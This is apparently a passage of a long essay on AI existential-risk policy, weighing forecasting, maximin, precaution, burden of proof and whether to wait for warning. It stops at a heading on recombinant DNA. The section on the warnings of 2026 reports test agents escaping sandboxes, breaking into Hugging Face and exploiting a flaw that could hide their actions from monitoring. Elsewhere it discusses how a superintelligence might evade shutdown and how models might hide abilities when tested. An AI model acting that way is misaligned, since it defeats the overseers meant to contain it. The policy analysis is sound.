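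Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that everyone who gives advice about AI is forecasting, whether or not they use numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but readers will interpret the word differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In the comments on their essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if the uncertainty is as great as they claim. He agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

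A decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a government considers a $1 billion safety programme that would remove 1% of the risk of extinction. If it values each American life at $10 million, the programme breaks even when the risk is about 1 in 34,000. A government that compares costs with benefits and rejects the programme is acting as if the risk is lower than that. If it rejects the programme because it doubts the 1% figure, it is still relying on an estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk.

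But a government may have reasons for refusing that are unrelated to the size of the risk. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating the principle that the state shouldn't restrict people on the basis of beliefs they can reasonably reject. Someone can oppose a licensing law for this reason without implying that the risk is small. The objection applies to coercion, but hardly at all to funding research.

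Stating numbers also exposes mistakes. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic might raise her estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the risk she started with. Nobody would have noticed the inconsistency if she had said only that she was "not very worried" now and would be "more worried" after an attack.

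Hickman's evidence that forecasting works is less convincing. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars have many precedents, and this forecast could be checked within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting has proved valuable for such events.

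Even an accurate probability of doom is hard to act on without knowing what precautions it assumes. Another reader of the Narayanan and Kapoor essay observed that people who give such a probability rarely state what they expect others to do to prevent doom. For an asteroid, we can consider what happens if nobody tries to deflect it. It is harder to picture AI without precautions, because companies work on making their systems controllable simply to satisfy customers who want products that do as they are told. An estimate of 1% could mean that the danger is small, or that it is large and people will probably deal with it. It would be safe to do less only in the first case.

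### Choosing by the worst outcome

Governments often have to act without the numbers they want. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, notes that US agencies must generally quantify the costs and benefits of a rule, but may also consider things that nobody knows enough to quantify. Decision theorists call the extreme case, in which no probability is more defensible than many others, deep uncertainty, and have proposed decision rules for it that don't use probabilities.

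The best known is maximin, which compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here is an invented example, in deaths:

| Policy | AI works well | AI causes accidents | AI escapes control | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0 | 10 million | 6 billion | 6 billion |
| Restrict | 5 million | 6 million | 1 billion | 1 billion |

The 5 million are people who die of diseases that AI would have helped cure. Someone who follows maximin restricts AI, since one billion deaths are better than six billion. They compare only the outcomes in the last column, so they would make the same choice if restriction led to 900 million deaths in the world where AI works well. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who lived by this rule could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

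Now suppose somebody imagines a pandemic that only advanced AI could stop. It kills 100 million people if governments have permitted AI, and all 8.2 billion if they have restricted it:

| Policy | Worst outcome before | Deaths in the pandemic | Worst outcome now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 6 billion | 100 million | 6 billion |
| Restrict | 1 billion | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |

Maximin now requires permitting AI, although nobody has any new evidence about the world. A supporter of restriction can reply that an AI that escapes control might also kill everyone. Both policies then have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally, even if one is a thousand times more likely to lead to it. This is a serious weakness in a rule for existential risks, because with enough imagination people can connect almost any policy to extinction.

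The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when people may use it. He took three conditions from John Rawls and added the last one himself:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
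- Every outcome on the list is realistic.

The last condition rules out the invented pandemic, unless someone can explain why only AI could stop it. But it also requires a judgement about likelihood, since a realistic outcome is one likely enough to belong on the list. That judgement is less precise than a probability, so people who can't agree on a number may still agree that a story is far-fetched, though they may disagree about that too. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic loss of control rests on doubtful assumptions, because a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at minor jobs long before anybody trusted it with important ones. Someone who agrees with them could leave "AI escapes control" off the list. Their argument is much weaker against a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, which they regard as an engineering problem.

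Under Gardiner's second condition, whether the rule supports a policy depends on how much people care about what the policy gives up. A law requiring developers to report dangerous test results gives up very little, so it easily meets the condition. A worldwide halt to AI research could give up treatments for cancer and dementia, and patients would not agree that they care little about those treatments.

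In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein reaches a similar position while criticizing strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulators to prevent any activity that might cause serious harm. He argues that inaction might cause serious harm too, so the principle forbids every option, including the precautions. But he accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes. When regulators can't assign probabilities and the worst outcomes are disastrous, they may reasonably choose the policy that avoids the worst of them. They should still consider the cost of the precaution, look for cheaper ways to get the same protection, and check whether the precaution creates dangers of its own. Sunstein's rule would not require a halt to AI if the halt itself could lead to disaster, but it could support inspections or emergency plans.

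### Testing an argument from mere possibility

Some arguments say that an action might lead to disaster without showing that it is likely to. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests testing them by looking for an equally possible disaster that might follow from not taking the action. If there is one, the two cancel out. If one choice still leaves more to fear, the uncertainty may be a reason to take precautions.

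Hansson's example is a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark. Building it might start a nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might not building it, and there is no reason to take either possibility more seriously. By contrast, releasing a new species of earthworm could upset the soil in unpredictable ways, while leaving the soil alone carries much less uncertainty. Hansson thinks such an asymmetry is necessary but not sufficient for taking an unknown danger seriously. He also asks whether the thing is new, whether its effects would be limited in space and time, and whether it would disturb a complex system that is now in balance.

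AI resembles the earthworm more than the bridge, because a machine that can outplan people would be new and copies of it could spread around the world in hours. The obvious danger of caution is losing the benefits of AI, including protection against some other catastrophe. For natural catastrophes, this danger has a known limit, since the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. The risks from nuclear war and engineered diseases have no such known limit, and a defender of rapid development could argue that we need AI to protect against them. She would have to explain how AI would help more than it harms, since it might also make both more likely.

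People can also end a delay of a few years, whereas extinction is permanent. The deaths of patients during the delay would be a real and irreversible loss, but later generations would still get the treatments. So some asymmetry remains in favour of caution about building systems that people might be unable to control.

A cautious policy doesn't automatically pass Hansson's test. Nonproliferation means limiting powerful AI to a few developers, through measures such as licences, export controls or a ban on publishing models that anyone can download. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that this would concentrate power and create single points of failure, so that one theft or mistake could undo the protection. These mechanisms are as specific as the ones on the other side. Hansson's test therefore works much better for deciding whether to worry than for choosing what to do.

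### Costs on both sides

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI ethics, the philosopher Vincent Müller notes that people can lose by being too cautious as well as by being too willing to take risks. In his chapter *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?* (2025), he rejects the idea that AI has created an "ethical singularity", a situation so unusual that people must concentrate entirely on either immediate or distant problems. He thinks the only serious argument for such a singularity combines the claim that the distant future will be ethically quite different with a form of fanaticism. He finds little support for either, and recommends balancing expected costs and benefits in the normal way.

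Müller's point implies that the 5 million deaths under "Restrict" in the table should count, though maximin ignores them. But normal balancing needs probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has. A government could combine the two views by considering every probability from the sceptic's 1 in 10,000 to the AI experts' 3%, and adopting whatever is worth its cost at both ends. A $1 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk passes, because it breaks even at 1 in 34,000. A $100 billion programme with the same effect breaks even at about 1 in 340, so it passes at the top of the range but not at the bottom, and people would have to argue about whether the risk is above 1 in 340.

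Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard is close to this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They list several that should be worthwhile however AI develops, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They call the general strategy resilience, which means preparing societies in advance to limit the damage from shocks they can't predict.

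The essay also recommends promoting competition, including through open models. It admits that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still advises governments to promote competition cautiously for now. This policy isn't robust by the essay's own definition, since it could do great harm if the authors have misjudged AI. A society can recover and learn from a power cut or a wave of fraud, but not from extinction, so building resilience reduces existential risk only if the disaster starts small enough for people to stop it.

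### The evidence dilemma

People who distrust the probabilities usually say that governments should wait for evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the difficulty an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while good evidence about its risks takes time to gather. Governments may adopt rules that don't work or do harm if they act early, or leave people exposed to a danger that has already arrived if they wait.

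In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of evidence draws attention to risks that are easy to measure and away from those that are new or hard to study. It can also serve the companies that would have to change. Tobacco firms in the 1960s and fossil fuel firms in the 1980s called for more research to postpone regulation. AI companies have an additional advantage because they hold much of the evidence and can keep it from the public, as Anthropic did with much of what METR found at the company.

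The comparison with tobacco is flawed because the tobacco industry was disputing a finding. By the mid-1960s, doctors had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and nobody has evidence of that quality about extinction from AI. Demands for proof have sometimes been a delaying tactic, but they aren't necessarily one here, since a critic with no financial interest can sincerely think the evidence is poor. The paper is more useful in its conclusion that the first aim of regulation should be to produce the missing evidence, and it proposes 15 goals for doing so.

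Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue similarly in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want policy to be shaped by evidence and to help produce more of it faster. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research on risks and to count the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits.

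People who disagree about the probability of extinction by a factor of a hundred can therefore support many of the same laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay offers a reason to do so, perhaps unintentionally. It calls a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. Its examples are a catastrophe from misaligned AI and the asteroid 2024 YR4. Astronomers kept observing the asteroid until they could practically rule out an impact, rather than dismissing the risk as speculative.

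More testing can reveal that an AI model is dangerous, but passing the tests is weaker evidence that it is safe. Häggström (2025) gives two reasons in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Waiting for conclusive evidence could therefore mean waiting indefinitely, and people still have to decide what developers may do in the meantime.

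### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when neither side can prove its case. If the probabilities are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor say, the side that carries the burden will usually lose.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, because they use high estimates of the risk to justify limits on other people's freedom. They must therefore defend those estimates, including against the charge that they are inflated. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It would disregard forecasts more than about ten years ahead and require anyone who wants to regulate private companies to show that the companies cause real harm. That standard can work for pollution or fraud, where harms happen one after another and regulators can respond to the early ones. It can't work for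 extinction, because nobody could show the harm until it was too late to prevent it.

Häggström thinks AI companies should show convincingly, before they release a system, that the risk is small. He compares them to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the driver, AI companies expose eight billion people to a risk without asking them. Häggström agrees that no reliable probabilities exist, yet he judges the current risk to be well above 10%. His argument doesn't depend on that estimate and is stronger without it, because a driver who has no idea whether the car will clear the gap shouldn't jump either.

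His rule needs a definition of "small". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for what AI might achieve, partly because AI could protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. With an independent 2% risk at every release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He also accepts that asking for each person's consent, as medicine does, won't work here, because no large project could go ahead if everyone had a veto. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which voters know about the risk.

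The other approaches divide the burden of proof. Under Gardiner's rule, those who want precautions must show that the danger is realistic and that the precautions give up little of value, but they needn't show that the danger is probable. Sunstein adds that they must consider the harm the precautions could do. Hansson asks both sides to look for dangers in their own proposals. Casper and colleagues would let governments demand information before anyone has proved harm, and companies would have to explain why they should keep it secret. Müller's balancing starts with no presumption in favor of either side.

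The law already sets different burdens of proof for different products. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, while for a dietary supplement the government generally has to show that the product is unsafe. The difference partly reflects how much harm lawmakers thought a mistake would do. By the same reasoning, a government would need little evidence to ask AI developers for test results, but a lot to ban a whole line of research. A developer would have little to prove before releasing a slightly improved chatbot. It would have much more to prove before releasing a system far more capable than any before it, with no way to recall the copies, and a lack of evidence that the system is dangerous would not be enough.

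## Choose between acting now, waiting and putting present harms first

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an interviewer that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In the full remark, quoted in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng granted that people might colonise Mars within a few hundred years and die of pollution there, but thought it "just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference a year later and expected AI to take people's jobs.

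Stuart Russell answered him in IEEE Spectrum in 2019. He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Russell also rejected the comparison with Mars, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggested comparing AI research to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe. TIME retells another of his analogies, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an out-of-office reply.

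In the asteroid and alien stories, people know that something is coming and roughly when. Ng denied that this was true of dangerous AI. He saw no path to it from the software of 2015, and he thought human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. He gave no date for human-level AI, but said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. Recent surveys of researchers point to human-level AI within this century, but someone who shares Ng's view could still say that no one has yet seen evidence that a dangerous machine is coming.

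Ng also said that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, and Russell didn't address this in his reply. Ng's point was reasonable in 2015, but it is much less so now that researchers can study AI agents that evade the controls meant to contain them.

### Lead time and warning

Waiting is safe only if the warning is at least as long as the lead time. The warning is the time between a sign of danger that people recognise and the disaster, and the lead time is how long protective measures take to work. Fifty years' warning of an asteroid is enough if a mission to deflect it takes 15 years, but not if the mission takes 60.

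The case for waiting depends less on when AGI arrives than on whether people will have enough warning to complete the precautions. They might have only a year's warning of AGI in 2080 if it came from one unexpected discovery, but ten years' warning of AGI in 2040 if it came through steady improvement that everyone could follow. The 2025 Brookings commentary's view that time remains is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how long the precautions will take. These could include new laws, an international agreement and research that nobody has yet done.

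According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and wanted policymakers to concentrate on nearer-term problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The committee also accepted that a catastrophe couldn't be ruled out and noted the lack of early-warning indicators, without which it is hard to know when to stop waiting.

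### What waiting costs

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy 1,000 units of value. Preparation costs 2 units and halves the risk. Acting now therefore costs

2 + 0.5% × 1,000 = 7 units

in expectation, compared with 10 for never preparing at all.

Someone who waits prepares only if an alarm sounds. Say that an alarm, true or false, sounds with probability 10%, so the expected cost of preparing falls to 0.2. Let w be the probability that a real threat gives warning in time. Preparation then prevents an expected loss of 5w instead of 5, and waiting costs

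0.2 + 10 − 5w = 10.2 − 5w.

This is less than 7 only if w is above 64%. If a real threat has a 50% chance of giving warning in time, the figure for waiting is 7.7, so acting now is better. If the chance is 80%, the figure falls to 6.2, so waiting is better.

Changing one number at a time shows what the answer depends on:

| Change from the example | Expected cost of acting now | Chance of timely warning above which waiting is cheaper |
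|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 64% |
| Preparation costs 4 | 9 | 28% |
| Chance of disaster is 2% | 12 | 82% |
| Chance of disaster is 0.2% | 3 | Waiting is always cheaper |
| Alarm sounds with probability 50% | 7 | 80% |
| Late preparation removes only a quarter of the risk | 7 | Waiting is never cheaper |

A low probability strengthens the case for waiting. At 0.2%, preparing now would cost 2 units to prevent an expected loss of 1. But that result depends on fixing the loss at 1,000. If the loss were 10,000, preparing now would prevent an expected loss of 10, and waiting would be cheaper only if w were above 82%.

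The last row matters most for AI because hurried precautions may work less well. For example, a government might be able to pass an emergency law in a month but not train enough inspectors to enforce it. If late preparation removes only a quarter of the risk, waiting results in a loss of 7.7 even when a warning is certain.

In this example, a patient person also has to tolerate many false alarms. With w at 64%, a true alarm sounds only 0.64% of the time, and about fifteen in sixteen alarms are false. The calculation assumes people pay for preparation after every alarm. If they stop responding after a few false ones, w falls.

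Monitoring can also improve warning. Suppose that it costs 0.5 and raises w from 50% to 80%. Waiting with monitoring then costs 6.7, which is less than either acting now (7) or waiting without it (7.7). This gives even a sceptic who thinks more expensive precautions can wait a good reason to fund AI testing and accident reporting.

### Checkpoints

The 2023 Noema essay by Blake Richards and three other AI researchers gives reasons to expect plenty of warning. It assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, then describes "checkpoints" that AI would have to pass before it could kill everyone. People would see each one coming and could intervene.

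Most of these checkpoints concern AI's dependence on people, who provide the electricity, chips and repairs that machines need. A superintelligence would not benefit from humanity's extinction until mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories could run without workers, and robotics is progressing much more slowly than software. AI also could not kill large numbers of people by force unless it controlled weapons of mass destruction, and governments can refuse to give it that control. Richards and his colleagues consider that AI might manipulate people into building or launching things for it, and they recommend addressing this through work on present-day scams and misinformation.

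Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument and find most of the checkpoints unconvincing. They separate the checkpoints that come before superintelligence exists from those that come after. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to kill them and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the AI would expect this and prepare for it, and that by then a shutdown might also disable power grids and banks.

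This reply is less effective against the point about physical dependence. Money and stolen passwords aren't enough to produce a chip factory, which takes years to build and thousands of people to run. A machine that killed those people early would probably soon break down. But it could wait, since companies have their own reasons to automate each step, such as saving money, and wouldn't need to be tricked into it. Dependence also protects people only from extinction. A ruler can depend completely on farmers and still oppress them, and Ord's definition of existential risk includes a permanent dystopia.

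Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising. As Steven Pinker wrote, the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. But that requires people to recognise that the next system is dangerous, and everyone who could build it to refrain. People may not recognise the danger, because new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning and tools that seem to explain how a model works can mislead. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

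A checkpoint therefore helps only if there is a visible sign, someone recognises it, and people who can act do so in time. In the example above, w is the chance that all three happen. If their chances are 90%, 80% and 80%, w is 58%, which is too low to justify waiting. If each is 90%, w is 73%, which is high enough. People who disagree slightly about each step can reach opposite conclusions about waiting, and until recently they had very little evidence about any of the steps.

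### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website AI developers use to share models and data. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and that the intrusion was an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. In *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, Muncaster (2026) reports how the company described the event.

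According to the same technical report, agents had already communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they had compromised an internal system and caused an outage. The first irregular behaviour therefore came about two months before the break-in. Schmidt was right that people would notice, but the victims noticed first. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself before OpenAI had told it anything, and that the agents had already taken data by then.

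Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI responded in August by pausing its frontier training and moving resources to safety. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, announced at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

It happened again in September, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October.

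The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another outside safety organisation, Redwood Research, found several further weaknesses in a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked this. The company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review it began only after the July incident.

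These events give some support to the case for waiting. A fairly small accident came before any large one, and developers responded within weeks. Swoboda and colleagues noted in early 2025 that no laboratory had agreed to pause, but by the end of August 2026 two had stopped some of their own training. Anyone who thinks there is almost no chance that companies will respond to a warning has to explain why these companies did.

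But the timing is discouraging. The July break-in happened despite two months of warning from irregular behaviour, and the September escape happened despite two more months of repairs. Fixing the problem needed more time than the warning gave, even though engineers understand computer security far better than they understand how to control a superintelligence. The companies also disagree on the remedy. OpenAI now trains its leading models in an "offline world" of stored web pages, whereas Anthropic, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, thinks complex web research is hard to simulate faithfully offline.

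The companies also gave up little by pausing, compared with what a serious danger might require. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and each company stopped because of its own accidents, so neither needed an agreement with a rival. Competition had already affected Anthropic's policy in February, when, as Semafor reported, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can keep its place in the market after an 11-day pause but could expect to lose it after a two-year one, and nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that a company would stop for that long unless its rivals did too.

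Not every danger would give this kind of warning. The agents in July were trying to do well on a test, and they left enough traces for their victim to detect them. A system that had learned to behave well until it could no longer be stopped would cause no small accident first. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that careless or overeager systems will give some warning, but hardly any evidence about deceptive ones.

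### The distraction argument

Even if preparation is worth its cost, there might be a better use for the money. Ryan Calo considered this the strongest argument against dwelling on extinction. Many critics go further and say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called such talk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

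Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out AlgorithmWatch's version of this argument. They note that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that in 2022 a fellowship it funded placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They argue that fear of superintelligence suits technology companies, because profits continue if the machine stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. They add that, meanwhile, nobody holds the companies to account for discrimination or the manipulation of users.

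Loi and colleagues accept that work on near and distant risks could in theory be complementary. They think the two conflict when people multiply a small probability of extinction by an almost infinite number of future lives, because no present harm can outweigh the result. They write that one framework "is designed to override the other". This is a fair criticism of the most extreme forms of longtermism, but it doesn't apply to someone who counts only people alive today, as Jones does in the baseline of his spending model. The expected loss is then finite, and present harms can outweigh it.

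Later events have also weakened their claim about profits. In 2026, two companies stopped training models they hoped to sell, over fears of losing control of AI. And one funder's $336 million for safety research is not evidence that anybody working on discrimination received less as a result.

### A finite pool of worry

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that worrying more about one danger might leave less worry for others. Some threats also attract more worry than they deserve because they make good stories. Conservationists see a similar problem, since people will give money to save the Siberian tiger but not the sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça think that Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, has the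 tiger's kind of appeal as an extinction threat and that climate change, like the mole-rat, lacks it.

To show what goes wrong, they distinguish intrinsic reasons for worrying more, meaning new evidence about the threat, from extrinsic ones, meaning anything else, such as a film with good actors. They compare someone who worries too much about superintelligence to a tourist who buys insurance against kidnapping by terrorists in a place that has never had terrorism. The insurer would also sell that tourist cover against alien abduction.

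This is a helpful way to examine one's own fears, but Agar and Vilaça acknowledge that they haven't estimated how much worry superintelligence deserves, so they can't show that it gets too much. By their definition, METR's measurements and the incidents of 2026 are intrinsic reasons to worry somewhat more. The pool of worry may also constrain a society less than it constrains a person. Agar and Vilaça note that eight billion people can divide the work of worrying, so someone looking for a cancer treatment can leave the climate to others.

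As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument, talk of existential risk supposedly distracts from present harms through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

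They find little support for the argument at any of these points. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the rise more simply. Executives influence policy in every industry, and they usually play down risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as harmful.

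Swoboda and colleagues are right that critics have more often asserted than shown that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms. But their own evidence consists largely of examples. Newsom's veto shows that one politician wasn't distracted, though it is weak evidence of how thousands of officials and researchers spend their time. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues do concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of extinction.

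### Testing for distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments involved 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

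Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

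If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. Mostly they didn't:

| Effect of reading about existential risk | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
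| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would appear to succeed by chance, and the significance labels correct for this. One result does point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would have less impact, though after the correction this result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). The larger third study found no such effect. In every group in that study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

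This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats it as proof that the distraction claim is untrue, which goes too far. Participants answered just after reading five headlines, and years of coverage might affect them differently. They also rated each danger separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a ministry with a fixed budget can spend more on one danger only by spending less on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in its review of the evidence. The experiments count against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

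In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Other research also suggests that extinction does not dominate the public debate. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed news from 27 countries and found that existential risks made up a small part of the coverage, far less than social and legal risks. Environmental risks received even less, which fits Agar and Vilaça's complaint about dull threats. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI. Campaigners who fear extinction may therefore win more support for regulating AI by talking about these harms instead.

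### Choosing what to fund

Opportunity cost remains even if nobody is distracted, because someone with a limited budget still has to choose. In the worked example, spending 2 units on preparation prevents an expected loss of 5. If spending the same 2 units on fighting AI-assisted fraud would prevent a loss of 8, and there is no more money, fighting fraud should come first. With 4 units available, it makes sense to pay for both, unless a second 2 units spent on fraud would also prevent a loss of more than 5. It often won't, because people usually stop the easiest frauds first.

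"Present harms first" can mean giving present harms the larger share of resources, which is often sensible, or dealing with them before starting on anything else. Fraud and discrimination are unlikely ever to end completely, so under the second policy, work on existential risk would probably never begin.

The money doesn't have to come from work on present harms, either. Open Philanthropy's $336 million is about 1.3% of the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in one year. A government that wanted more of both kinds of safety work could tax AI companies or require them to pay for independent testing. Expert time is harder to increase, since someone who understands how AI models fail can spend a given week on only one project. Governments can also pass only so many laws a year, as Noema reasonably points out.

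Some measures address both present harms and existential risk, so the order of priorities hardly affects the case for them. Richards and his colleagues think nearly everyone could agree to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command. They also support research on detecting AI systems that manipulate people, which would help with fraud today and might help with a more capable system later. The incidents of 2026 point to another example, better monitoring of AI agents. It protects companies from break-ins now, and it is also how a developer would notice a more dangerous system escaping its control.

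Work on present harms can also reduce existential risk indirectly. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate, leaving the world unable to respond to a threat to its survival. They don't estimate how likely this is, and say it needs research. But if warnings are useful only when institutions can act on them, protecting courts, elections and a free press is also part of preparing for AI.

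Other measures do involve a trade-off between reducing future risks and addressing present harms. Limiting the release of open models, which anybody can download and run, might keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists. But according to the Noema essay, it could make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. The essay also warns that researchers who have to fill in questionnaires about extinction may spend less effort checking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. A law that covers only the largest models would miss a small program that wrongly denies people housing, but extending it to every program could leave inspectors too little time to examine the most powerful ones.

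In these cases someone has to compare the harms, so the size of the existential risk matters again. The comparison is easier if the restriction is narrow. A rule that bans publishing a model only if it fails a test for help with biological weapons would leave most open models available. Regulators could also require developers to give outside researchers access to withheld models, which would preserve some of the transparency that critics of such limits want.

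## Compare how other speculative technologies were judged

People have had to decide before whether to guard against a catastrophe when nobody had seen any sign of it. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, then resumed them under strict rules. In 2004, leading British scientists advised the government not to base policy on fears of self-replicating nanotechnology. Since 2024, many scientists and funders have been trying to prevent anyone from building mirror-image bacteria.

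### Recombinant DNA

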